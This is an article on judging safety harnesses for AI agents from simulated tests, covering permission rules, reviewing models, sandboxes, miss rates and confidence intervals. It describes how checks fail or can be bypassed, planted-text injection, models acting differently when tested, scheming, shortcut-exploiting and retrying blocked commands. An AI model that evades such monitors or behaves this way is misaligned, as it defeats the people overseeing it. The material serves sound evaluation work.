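# When simulated test results for AI safety harnesses count as evidence

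## Safety harnesses and how they are tested in simulation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a database. Agents write and run code, process refunds and edit company records, so a wrong step can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Developers therefore put checks, together called a safety harness, between the model's proposed actions and the systems it can change. Before launch there are no incidents to count, so developers estimate how well the harness works by running the agent in simulation, on invented tasks with imitated tools and users. How well the results predict real use depends on which parts of the test were real and on several assumptions about the parts that were not.

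### Three meanings of "harness"

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. An agent harness is the software that turns it into an agent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe a minimal harness as software that sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and repeats, with some memory to carry the state of the task from one call to the next. The harness supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control loop, but does not include the model's weights or the files and databases on which the agent works. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, describes an agent as the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness, where the harness determines what the model receives, how its actions run and when the episode ends.

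A test score reflects both the model and its harness. On a set of 50 mobile-software tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. Safety results can vary much more. The same paper cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily the company's models broke into computer systems outside their task. The measured propensity could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran under a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation and cannot be assumed to apply to others.

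The safety harness is the part of the agent harness that checks, blocks or escalates the agent's actions. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) usefully limits it to control mechanisms that work whether or not the model cooperates. Code that refuses a command to delete backups therefore counts, but a line in the prompt asking the agent to leave them alone does not. Usage has not settled, though. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies "safety harness" to prompts, memory, skills and permission policy, and keeps the word "guard" for a model that judges risk. For measuring how many harmful actions get through, it makes more sense to count the guard as part of the safety harness, since it does much of the blocking.

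An evaluation harness is separate software that starts the test runs, records and scores them, and adds up the results. De Macedo distinguishes it from the agent harness by timing. The agent harness acts during the task, while the evaluation harness assesses the run afterwards, from outside. Confusing the two can lead people to rely on protection that the product lacks. For example, a scorer that spots a leaked password in the record of a test run does not ship with the product, so it offers no protection after launch.

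### One tool call through a safety harness

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent proposes a shell command that deletes a folder of database backups.

The first checks are fixed rules, which in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, match a tool call by its tool and the text of the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which send the call to a person, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a broad ban overrides a narrow exception. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they have gaps. For example, a Claude Code rule that bans edits to a folder of secrets blocks the agent's own file tools and shell commands that write to the folder. But Anthropic's developer guide notes that a script run by the agent can still open the files itself and write to them.

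Closing that gap requires a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on files, processes and network connections. Gertler and colleagues list the sandbox and permissions as separate components because each can fail while the other works. An agent can destroy everything in its own workspace without leaving the sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped.

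In the example nobody has written a rule about backups, so the call goes on to a model-based check. A second language model receives the proposed command with some of the conversation and judges whether to let it run. Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both work this way. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate cascade. The system first checks whether the agent has the privilege to make the call at all, so that the judge model doesn't run on calls that would be refused anyway. A rule engine then gives the call a risk score between 0 and 1. Calls with low scores pass, calls with high scores are blocked, and those in the middle go to the judge, which answers safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the answer is uncertain, a further check looks at whether the call came from the user's own wishes or from text that an attacker planted.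 For the backups, the judge has to decide whether "free some disk space" covers deleting the only copies of a database, which a list of forbidden commands can't settle.

Some monitors can do more than approve or refuse a plan. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives its monitor four options: run the plan, refuse it, ask the user to confirm, or send it back for repair. When the monitor asks the user, the check depends on that person's judgment, which is not always reliable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) warns that users approve commands they do not understand because they are tired or lack expertise. Some users also write rules so loose that few commands still need their approval. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

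The last part of the harness is the log, which does not block actions but is needed to count errors later. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says the log can include user prompts, approval decisions, tool call results and each network connection that the system allowed or denied.

Trębacz and colleagues give figures, which they call illustrative, for 10,000 actions in internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model received the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These counts show that the reviewing model rarely interrupts work, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To find that out, someone would have to establish the right answer for each action, whereas in a simulation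 the tester already knows the right answers from building the cases.

### What is simulated and what is real

A simulated evaluation is a test in which the tasks, tools, users or attackers are stand-ins for real ones. It is made up of test situations called scenarios, such as a server with a full disk. The evaluation harness may run a scenario several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

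Almost everything around the agent can be a stand-in. A researcher or a language model writes the task, and a mock service answers the tool calls with invented data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that tests of conversational agents often need a second model to play the user. The attacker may be represented by a few hostile sentences in a web page the agent reads. A human expert can score the run, but more often the scorer is a program, which is fast but brittle, or another language model, which can handle open-ended cases but needs to be calibrated against human judgment.

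Few tests simulate all of this at once. HarnessAudit-Bench (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 210 tasks in eight fields, mixes simulated and real parts, as most do. In seven of the fields, including finance and healthcare, the tools read and write a small database of invented records, and the agent's changes persist. The software-engineering tasks use real files, real edits and real test runs. The benchmark imitates attacks by altering what a tool returns. Scoring combines fixed checks with judgments by a language model, GPT-5.4. The harnesses under test include the real Claude Code and Codex. Of the eleven earlier benchmarks that Liu and colleagues compare, some simulate every tool and one sends agents onto the live web.

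*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu's report for the United Nations University, distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases the agent acts in. A simulation replaces the environment, but the harness can be the same code that will ship, including the rule matcher, the reviewing model and its instructions, the sandbox and the log.

A simulated test runs real code on invented input, so its results are evidence, but some are stronger than others. Whether a deny rule matches depends only on the call and the settings, so a single run is enough to show that a command blocked in the test will also be blocked in production under the same settings. A reviewing model's verdict depends on the whole conversation it receives, including details such as file names and the wording of the user's request, so its error rate may differ on conversations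 outside the test.

Simulated tests usually have no human approver. Either the evaluation harness counts every escalation as a harm prevented, which assumes the approver would always read carefully and refuse correctly, or a script or model answers in the approver's place.

### Misses and false blocks

A safety harness can make two kinds of error, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines a rate for each. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the harness lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Take an invented test of 1,000 proposed actions, 100 of them harmful by design:

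| | Let through | Blocked | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 90 | 100 | false-negative rate: 10/100 = 10% |
| Harmless actions | 882 | 18 | 900 | false-positive rate: 18/900 = 2% |

Each rate has its own denominator, so adding more harmful cases of the same kind changes neither. It does change overall accuracy, which makes accuracy a poor summary. The harness in the table is right 97.2% of the time. A harness that blocked nothing would be right 90% of the time on this test, and 99.9% of the time in a setting where one action in a thousand is harmful.

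The number of harmful actions that a harness lets through in real use is *N* × *p* × *FNR*, where *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the share of them that are harmful, and *FNR* is the false-negative rate. With 100,000 actions, one in a thousand of them harmful, the harness in the table would let 10 harmful actions through and block 1,998 harmless ones. A simulated test can be used to estimate the false-negative rate, but not *p* if the tester chose the proportion of harmful cases. A claim that a deployed harness will fail "as often" as it did in simulation therefore has to refer to the failure rate per harmful action.

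Results also depend on what counts as one case, such as a single action or a whole run. In one of the tests that Trębacz and colleagues report, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it. If its errors were independent, a reviewer that catches half of harmful actions would catch seven of every eight runs that contain three harmful actions.

Even with a working product and real users, OpenAI relied on simulation to estimate how many harmful actions Auto-review lets through, because ordinary traffic inside the company contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those in which planted text had hijacked the agent. OpenAI measured false blocks on real traffic, where Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox.

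### From a simulated pass to safe use

Imagine that a safety harness lets through 2% of harmful actions in a simulated test, and that its developer had set a limit of 5%. The harness passes. To get from this pass to a statement about the product, one needs six premises:

1. The test estimated the rate precisely.
2. The score measured the harm that matters.
3. The scenarios resemble real use.
4. The stand-ins respond as real users and tools would.
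5. The agent behaves the same when tested as when deployed.
6. The tested configuration is the one deployed.

The conclusion is that the deployed system will fail about as often as the simulated one. If a premise is false, the deployed system may do better or worse than its score, and the score is no longer a reason to expect either. A false premise therefore doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

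Precision is the only one of the six that more runs and scenarios can improve. If the first premise fails, a harness may pass by luck. For example, a harness that misses one harmful action in ten has about a 12% chance of catching all twenty in a test of twenty independent harmful actions (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

A score can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after opening records it had no authority to read. A judge that checks only the answer counts that run as safe. The false-negative rate then covers only the harms visible at the end of a run, leaving the developer with no information about the others.

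The third premise matters because a false-negative rate is an average over different kinds of harm, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the test. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the synthetic cases of overstepping and 0.7% of the synthetic cases with planted text. In a test with nine cases of planted text for every case of overstepping, its overall rate would be 1.6%. With those proportions reversed, the same reviewer's rate would be 8.8%. If no scenario contains a particular kind of harm, the reviewer could miss every instance of it in real use without any effect on the score.

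Even a realistic scenario can unfold unrealistically, so the argument needs a separate premise that the stand-ins for users, tools and attackers behave like the real ones. A model playing the user may state its wishes more clearly than a hurried customer would. A mock database may never time out. Hostile text with fixed wording can't adapt after a refusal as a human attacker would. These differences put the deployed agent in situations that never arose in the test, and the safety harness then has to judge kinds of proposals that the test did not include.

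The fifth premise is that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being evaluated and potentially adjusts its behaviour. An agent that acts more carefully during a test will propose fewer or milder harmful actions. The safety harness then has little to catch, so a clean result may be due more to the agent's caution than to the harness's checks. A reviewing model may also treat an obvious test case differently from a real one.

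A simulated test result applies only to the configuration tested, which includes the model version, system prompt, list of rules, permission mode and set of tools. Gertler and colleagues observe that harnesses change between releases, between runs, and even within a run when an agent edits its own tools or settings. Users also change their harnesses, so an error rate measured with the default settings does not apply to someone who has allowed every Python command.

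## What a simulation study must state, and which claims it can support

A statistician who estimates a treatment's effect from hospital records cannot check the estimate, because nobody knows the true effect. Statisticians therefore also test their methods on simulated data. They choose a true effect, generate many data sets with that effect, apply the method to each one and compare the estimates with the true effect. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, treat such a study as an experiment and set out what its report should contain. Their scheme also works well for safety harnesses, where the tester decides in advance which actions are harmful and then counts how many get through.

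In one of their own simulations, they generated trials of 500 patients in which the treatment cut the death rate by about 39%, and analysed each trial with three standard models. One of the models assumes that the death rate stays constant over time. On data where the rate rose, this model underestimated the effect by about a tenth. Its 95% confidence intervals still contained the true value 96% of the time, because they were too wide, which offset the bias. A researcher with real data would have seen neither error, because the true effect would be unknown, and one who ran the simulation but checked only the intervals would have missed the bias.

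### The five elements of ADEMP

Morris and colleagues ask researchers to state a simulation study's aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures (ADEMP). They also reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, later did the same for 100 articles from three psychology journals. Both reviews found large gaps in work by methodologists.

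How to read a result depends on the study's aim. Some studies check that a method works in the settings it was designed for, while others use extreme settings to find where it fails. Catching 95% of harmful commands is a good result for a permission gate if the commands were hard to judge, but a poor one if a short list of forbidden words would have stopped them all.

The data-generating mechanism is the procedure that produces the simulated cases. It can be a formula with chosen parameters, or repeated sampling from a real data set. In the medical review, 97 studies used a formula, and 69 of those did not base their parameters on any data. By contrast, one study took its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses. Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together where possible, since a method may work on small samples and on skewed data but fail on samples that are both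 small and skewed.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Of the 64 medical studies that had one, 13 did not state it, and Siepe and colleagues could not identify the target in 20% of the psychology studies. This omission can lead to false conclusions. For example, two common analyses of a trial can give different odds ratios that are both correct, because one adjusts for the patients' age and so answers a different question. Someone who overlooked this would conclude that one of the ratios is biased. A harness tester who compares one product's miss rate per action with another's miss rate per run makes the same mistake.

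*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Two models can differ clearly in accuracy on the benchmark without differing clearly across the population.

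The methods are the procedures under test. They should include serious competitors and, as a check on the code, a method whose behaviour the researcher already knows. The plan should also say what happens when a method returns no answer. Only 19% of the psychology studies reported how often this happened. If a method fails on the hardest data sets and the researcher drops them, its average performance improves.

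Performance measures, such as bias or error rate, summarise how well each method did. They are estimates because a study uses a finite number of runs, and the Monte Carlo standard error measures the resulting uncertainty. It was missing from 93 of the 100 medical articles. Of the 87 articles that reported how many runs they used, only four gave a reason for that number.

Weak simulation studies can shape practice for years. Siepe and colleagues give the example of the rule that a logistic regression needs ten events for every variable. Researchers have cited this rule more than 8,000 times, but others later failed to replicate the simulation study behind it.

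### Settings that favour one's own method

A complete report doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing favourable settings. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* by inventing a prediction method that they had no reason to expect would work better than existing ones. In a preregistered test, it performed almost exactly like the elastic net, the established method they had based it on. They then changed how the data were generated, dropped the elastic net from the comparison and reported only the conditions with little data per variable. With these changes, the new method looked better than its competitors. A researcher could plausibly justify each change, for instance by saying that they left out some results because journals want short papers.

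Pawel and colleagues did this on purpose. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the same effect in ordinary published work. They took two pairs of rival methods and tested each method on the study design its rival's inventors had used. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers, mainly because the data sets were different. Four methods are a small sample, and bias is only one explanation. Another is that inventors know their own field best and build tests that resemble it.

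Both explanations apply to safety harnesses. The people who build a gate often write its test scenarios, and they will think first of the failures they designed it to stop. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron as saying that it is "very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison". The paper proposes that some researchers contribute methods, others contribute data-generating mechanisms, and a shared benchmark runs every method on every mechanism.

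An easier remedy is preregistration, publishing a time-stamped plan before running the study. Siepe and colleagues provide a template that follows ADEMP and suggest that researchers also state beforehand what performance they would consider unacceptable. Researchers can still change the plan if they disclose the changes. In their own example, Siepe and colleagues raised the number of runs after registering and said so.

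Preregistration is weaker for simulations than for clinical trials. A trial takes years and needs patients, while a simulation may take an afternoon, so a researcher can run it, pick the settings that worked and only then register the plan. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this, as do Siepe and colleagues. For a harness, a stronger safeguard is to have an outside group write the scenarios and keep them from the developer until the gate is final.

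### A plan for a permission gate

Take a gate in which a language model reviews the shell commands that fixed rules leave undecided. Its developer wants to know how often it approves commands that go beyond what the user asked for. In the threat model for its own gate, Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, planted instructions and a model that pursues goals of its own. An invented plan might look like this:

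| Element | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Aims | Decide whether the gate lets through fewer than 5% of commands that overstep the user's request, and whether it beats the previous version |
| Data-generating mechanisms | Written coding sessions, each ending in a planted command. Four kinds of overstep (deleting data, using a found password, sending data outside, skipping a safety check), two wordings of the request (precise or vague) and two session lengths make 16 conditions, with 50 sessions in each. Every session has a twin in which the user authorises the same command |
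| Estimand | The probability that the gate approves an unauthorised command, with equal weight on the 16 conditions, across all sessions that this procedure could produce |
| Methods | The new gate with default settings; the previous gate; a dummy that approves everything; a dummy that refuses everything |
| Performance measures | False-negative rate on the 800 unauthorised commands and false-positive rate on their 800 twins, each with its standard error; number of reviews that end without a verdict |

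The developer plants the commands because a live agent might overstep in very few sessions. Planting guarantees 800 harmful cases, but it means the study cannot measure how often the agent oversteps on its own.

The twins test whether the gate's verdict depends on the user's wishes. A gate that used only the command would give both twins the same verdict, so its two error rates would add up to 100%, however cautious or lenient it was. The dummies test the scoring code. The one that approves everything must have a false-negative rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, and any other result means the code has a bug.

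Morris and colleagues warn against confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the method under test. The developer knows which sessions contain an overstep, and a folder named "attack_03" would reveal this to the gate. In the test, the gate should receive exactly what it receives in the product. Anthropic's gate receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

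The plan also has to fix the weight of each type of case, because the overall miss rate depends on the mix. If the gate misses 2% of oversteps after a precise request and 30% after a vague one, it fails with equal weights (16% overall) and passes with nine precise requests for every vague one (4.8%). A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can get either verdict and defend it.

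Finally, the developer needs a rule for interpreting the result. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what can be inferred from benchmark scores, proposes registering which results would support a claim, which would defeat it and which would leave it unresolved. Here the claim could count as supported if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 5%, and as defeated if the whole interval lies above 5%. An interval that includes 5% would leave the claim unresolved, and the developer could not report it as a pass.

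### Conclusions about a method and conclusions about the world

To illustrate their template, Siepe and colleagues simulated experiments that measured 100 participants before and after a treatment. One way of analysing the data detected real effects at least as often as two others. This result holds for data drawn from the probability distribution they stated, whether or not any real experiment resembles it. A psychologist who reads it has to judge whether her own data fit. She can check the sample size and the correlation between the two measurements, but other features are harder to check. For example, Bartoš and colleagues note that a researcher can see how much data is missing but usually not why.

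A harness developer wants to draw a conclusion about the world, so they have to do the psychologist's part of the work as well as the statistician's. The psychologist's part is harder here, because she can compare her data with a formula, but no formula describes test scenarios that a language model wrote from a prompt. The true answer is also less certain. A statistician sets the true effect as a number in the code, whereas a tester decides what counts as "unauthorised" by interpreting what an imagined user wanted, and real users might disagree.

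*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reduces the premises behind any inference from a test to deployment to three: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and good behaviour that extends beyond the cases tested. A harness developer needs all three, whereas a statistician describing a method under a stated mechanism needs only the first. Bartoš and colleagues write that simulations alone cannot establish how closely a mechanism approximates reality.

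### Six claims in order of what they require

Claims about a safety harness differ widely in how much they require of the simulator. The six below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

1. *The gate's logic works as specified.* This needs the real code and settings, and almost nothing from the simulated world. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, should stop and turn to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A tester can check this with a dummy reviewer that refuses everything and a task of no realism whatsoever.

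2. *A failure is possible.* One run is enough, provided that the harm is genuine and that the situation could arise in real use. The situation doesn't have to be common.

3. *Harness A beats harness B in this simulator.* Both harnesses must face the same scenarios with the same effort spent on tuning, and there must be enough runs to rule out luck. The simulator need not be realistic, as long as the claim stays inside it.

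4. *The gate misses a given share of harmful actions under stated conditions.* This needs an estimand, correct labels and a description of the conditions that lets a reader tell what the number covers.

5. *The deployed product causes harm at a given rate.* The scenarios, stand-ins and agent behaviour must now match real use, and someone must know how often the agent attempts harmful actions.

6. *Disasters are rarer than a given limit.* All of the above must hold for the most extreme cases, including kinds of disaster that nobody thought to simulate. An average says little here, because a low rate of harm may consist of deleted scratch files or of one deleted customer database.

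*When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends splitting any claim that combines several of these steps. For example, "Our gate is 95% effective" sounds like the fifth claim, but the evidence for it usually supports the fourth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) separates these claims. It reports that the company's gate missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and cautions that this should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic because the attacks were designed to find the gate's weak points.

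An unrealistic simulator often affects two harnesses unequally, so it can distort comparisons between them as well as their absolute rates. Suppose that harness A misses 1% of attacks through planted text and 20% of oversteps, while harness B misses 5% and 8%. In a test with nine planted texts for every overstep, A has the lower overall miss rate, 2.9% against 5.3%. With the proportions reversed, B has the lower rate, 7.7% against 18.1%. If one harness does better in every category, however, no change in the mix of those categories can reverse the ranking. A developer who reports results by category therefore lets readers see whether a comparison is likely to hold outside the simulator.

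### Simulated failures and simulated passes

If a gate lets one harmful command through, it does not stop all harmful commands, but a thousand blocked commands don't prove that it does. For this reason, people often trust a simulated failure more than a simulated pass. This asymmetry applies to claims about what is possible, but not to claims about rates. For example, one miss in 800 doesn't refute a claim that the gate misses fewer than 5% of harmful commands.

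*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A finding that a model can do something still holds for the conditions in which testers observed it. Claims about how often the model does it become weaker, and claims that the rate is below some limit can be false. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence indicates that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in deployment, that makes it 25%, and the model exceeds the limit despite having passed the test.

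Simulated failures can also be unreal. A scorer may count the deletion of a temporary file as data loss. A mock service may lack a function the agent needs, so that the agent can finish the task only by using someone else's password. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations lists such broken problems as a standard risk and adds that testers can overstate the danger by giving an attacker too large a budget. A research set-up can also greatly inflate a result, as in the OpenAI break-in experiments that Gertler and colleagues cite.

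A developer who tightens the rules in response to an artefact of this kind will block more harmless actions, and annoyed users may switch the gate off. But the objection doesn't make failures and passes equally weak evidence, because a failed run gives the tester something specific to check. The tester can give the conversation and command from that run to the production gate, and run the command on a real but disposable server. If the gate approves the command and the files disappear, the failure was not an artefact. The second claim in the list leaves open how often users would end up in that situation.

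A pass offers no such starting point, although the same defects can cause one. If a mock tool crashes before a harmful command takes effect, the scorer records that no harm occurred. Capability tests have shown that checking successes carefully can change a result substantially. OpenAI's guidance describes a test by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that the model had obtained by exploiting shortcuts.

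Testers who examine only the failures bias the result. Suppose a gate misses 40 of 800 harmful commands, or 5%, and the tester finds that 10 of the misses are artefacts. Reclassifying them as catches lowers the miss rate to 3.75%. But if 10 of the 760 recorded catches were also artefacts and should have counted as misses, the correct rate is still 5%, and the tester can discover this only by reading a sample of the catches. A plan should therefore state in advance how many catches someone will read, and apply the same rules for discarding a run to catches and misses.

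### Where OpenAI's claim types fit

The same OpenAI guidance sorts the claims of third-party evaluations into three types and recommends a test set-up for each. To show that a model has a capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To test a safeguard, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could carry out.

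The comparison is the third claim in the ranking above. The other two types mostly concern what is possible. If a strong attack succeeds, the evaluators have shown that the safeguard can fail. If it doesn't, they have shown that the safeguard resists attackers with that much skill and money, which is why the guidance asks them to report the strategy and the budget. Results can depend heavily on the budget, so a safeguard that withstands an attack on a small budget may fail against one on a larger budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the 100 million limit.

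None of OpenAI's three types is a rate of harm in ordinary use. A test using the strongest available attacks best supports a claim about robustness, but it is badly suited to estimating a typical rate because those attacks are a poor sample of ordinary sessions. The guidance also leaves open, in a footnote, how to evaluate propensity, meaning how readily a model does harmful things of its own accord. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, requires evaluators to define what they are measuring before testing. But it deals mainly with automated tests of capability and excludes safeguard tests, agent tests, propensity and the interpretation of results. Neither document gives a procedure for supporting the fifth or sixth claim.

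### From a miss rate to harm in use

A numerical example shows the difference between the fourth claim and the fifth. Suppose that an agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 10,000 sessions, and that the gate misses 17% of such attempts, the rate Anthropic measured for its own gate on a small set of real cases. In 100,000 sessions, the agent would make 10 attempts, and on average 1.7 would get through. If it made ten times as many attempts, 17 would get through at the same miss rate. If the developer halved the miss rate while attempts rose tenfold, 8.5 would get through, five times as many as at the start.

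The miss rate alone therefore determines neither figure. The number of attempts also depends on the model, the users and the permissions they grant, and any of these can change while the gate stays the same. Even if a test uses a live agent instead of planted commands, the rate of attempts it measures depends on how many of the invented tasks make the agent likely to overstep.

The rate of harmful sessions also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Claude Code reports the refusal to the agent and instructs it to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Suppose an agent ignored this and tried three versions of the same harmful command, each with an independent 17% chance of approval. At least one version would be approved in 43% of cases, which makes 4.3 harmful sessions per 100,000 instead of 1.7. The decisions would probably not be independent, since a reviewer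 that blocks one version is likely to block the others, so the true figure should lie between the two.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* adds a practical test, which is that a claim about an outcome isn't ready for confirmation if nobody can observe that outcome. Before launch, nobody can count harmful attempts in real sessions, but a developer can offer a conditional statement. For example, it could state that fewer than two harmful actions per 100,000 sessions will get through if the agent attempts no more than one per 10,000 and the gate misses no more than 17% of them. The statement should also name the person who will count the attempts once the product is in use.

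## How much error comes from the number of runs and scenarios

The invented plan for a permission gate used 800 unauthorised commands, and the gate passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 5%. Whether 800 commands are enough depends on how far chance can move the measured rate from the true one. The formulas for calculating this are old, but AI evaluators seldom use them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

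### The standard error of a rate

Give a run the score 1 if the gate misses the harmful command and 0 if it catches it. If the true miss rate is *p*, a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the Monte Carlo standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Morris and colleagues rearrange this formula to choose the number of runs before a study starts: *n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/SE². Estimating a rate near 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point requires 0.05 × 0.95/0.005² = 1,900 independent runs. At a rate of 50%, where the variance is largest, the same precision requires 10,000. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs.

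With the plan's 800 commands, the standard error at a rate of 5% is 0.77 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the gate passes only if it misses 27 commands or fewer, which is 3.4%. A gate with a true miss rate of 4% meets the developer's own standard but would pass only about one time in five. For it to pass four times in five, the test would need about 3,500 commands. A developer who works this out beforehand can decide whether to run the larger test or accept that good gates will often end up "unresolved".

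### Small counts and zero failures

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. If the test records no misses, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the gate never misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data sets with known true rates and found that, even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

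The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this problem by working from the probabilities of the counts themselves. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. With zero misses there is no lower limit to find, so a tester can spend the whole 5% on the upper one. The chance of *n* independent runs without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

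*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which is why it is called the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when a small trial produces no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for that purpose. By the exact version, 299 clean runs support the claim that a gate misses fewer than 1% of harmful commands. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

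*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses the same limitation in terms of odds. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without harm, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of only 1.3, because a result without harm was likely at either rate.

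A report of zero failures also needs to state how many runs it covers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. In one Anthropic result, the count was of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts is a number of independent runs, so none fits the formula directly. A "0%" reported without counts is even less informative because rounding can hide failures. For example, three failures in 720 is also 0% to the nearest whole number.

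Statisticians disagree about the best interval for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. Arawjo also chose Wilson for single rates, after simulating tests with 15 to 100 items. The choice makes little difference when there are no misses. For 720 independent runs without a miss, the one-sided upper limit on the miss rate is 0.37% by Wilson's formula, 0.41% by the Bayesian method with a uniform prior, and 0.42% by the exact method. The exact method is the safer choice for a claim about safety. If the true miss rate were 0.38%, just above Wilson's limit, 720 runs would produce no misses about 6% of the time, more than the 5% the limit is supposed to allow.

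### Runs, scenarios and the simulator itself

All of these calculations assume independent runs, but ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. If the gate fails to detect a particular trick in one run, it will probably fail again in the next.

A simulated rate can differ from the real one for three reasons. The outputs of the agent and the reviewing model vary by chance from run to run. The scenarios are only a sample of those that the same procedure could have produced. Finally, even unlimited scenarios from that procedure would only reveal the simulator's own rate, and the difference between that rate and the rate in real use is the model discrepancy. For *k* scenarios run *m* times each, these errors add up as follows:

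expected squared error = σ²(runs)/(*km*) + σ²(scenarios)/*k* + *d*²

Here σ²(runs) is the average variance between runs of the same scenario, σ²(scenarios) is the variance of the miss rate across scenarios, and *d* is the model discrepancy. Running each scenario more often shrinks only the first term, while spreading a fixed number of runs over more scenarios shrinks only the second, and neither affects *d*.

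Suppose a gate catches everything in nine-tenths of all possible scenarios and misses half the time in the rest, so that its average miss rate is 5%. The standard error then depends heavily on how the tester divides the runs:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5 points |
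| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 points |

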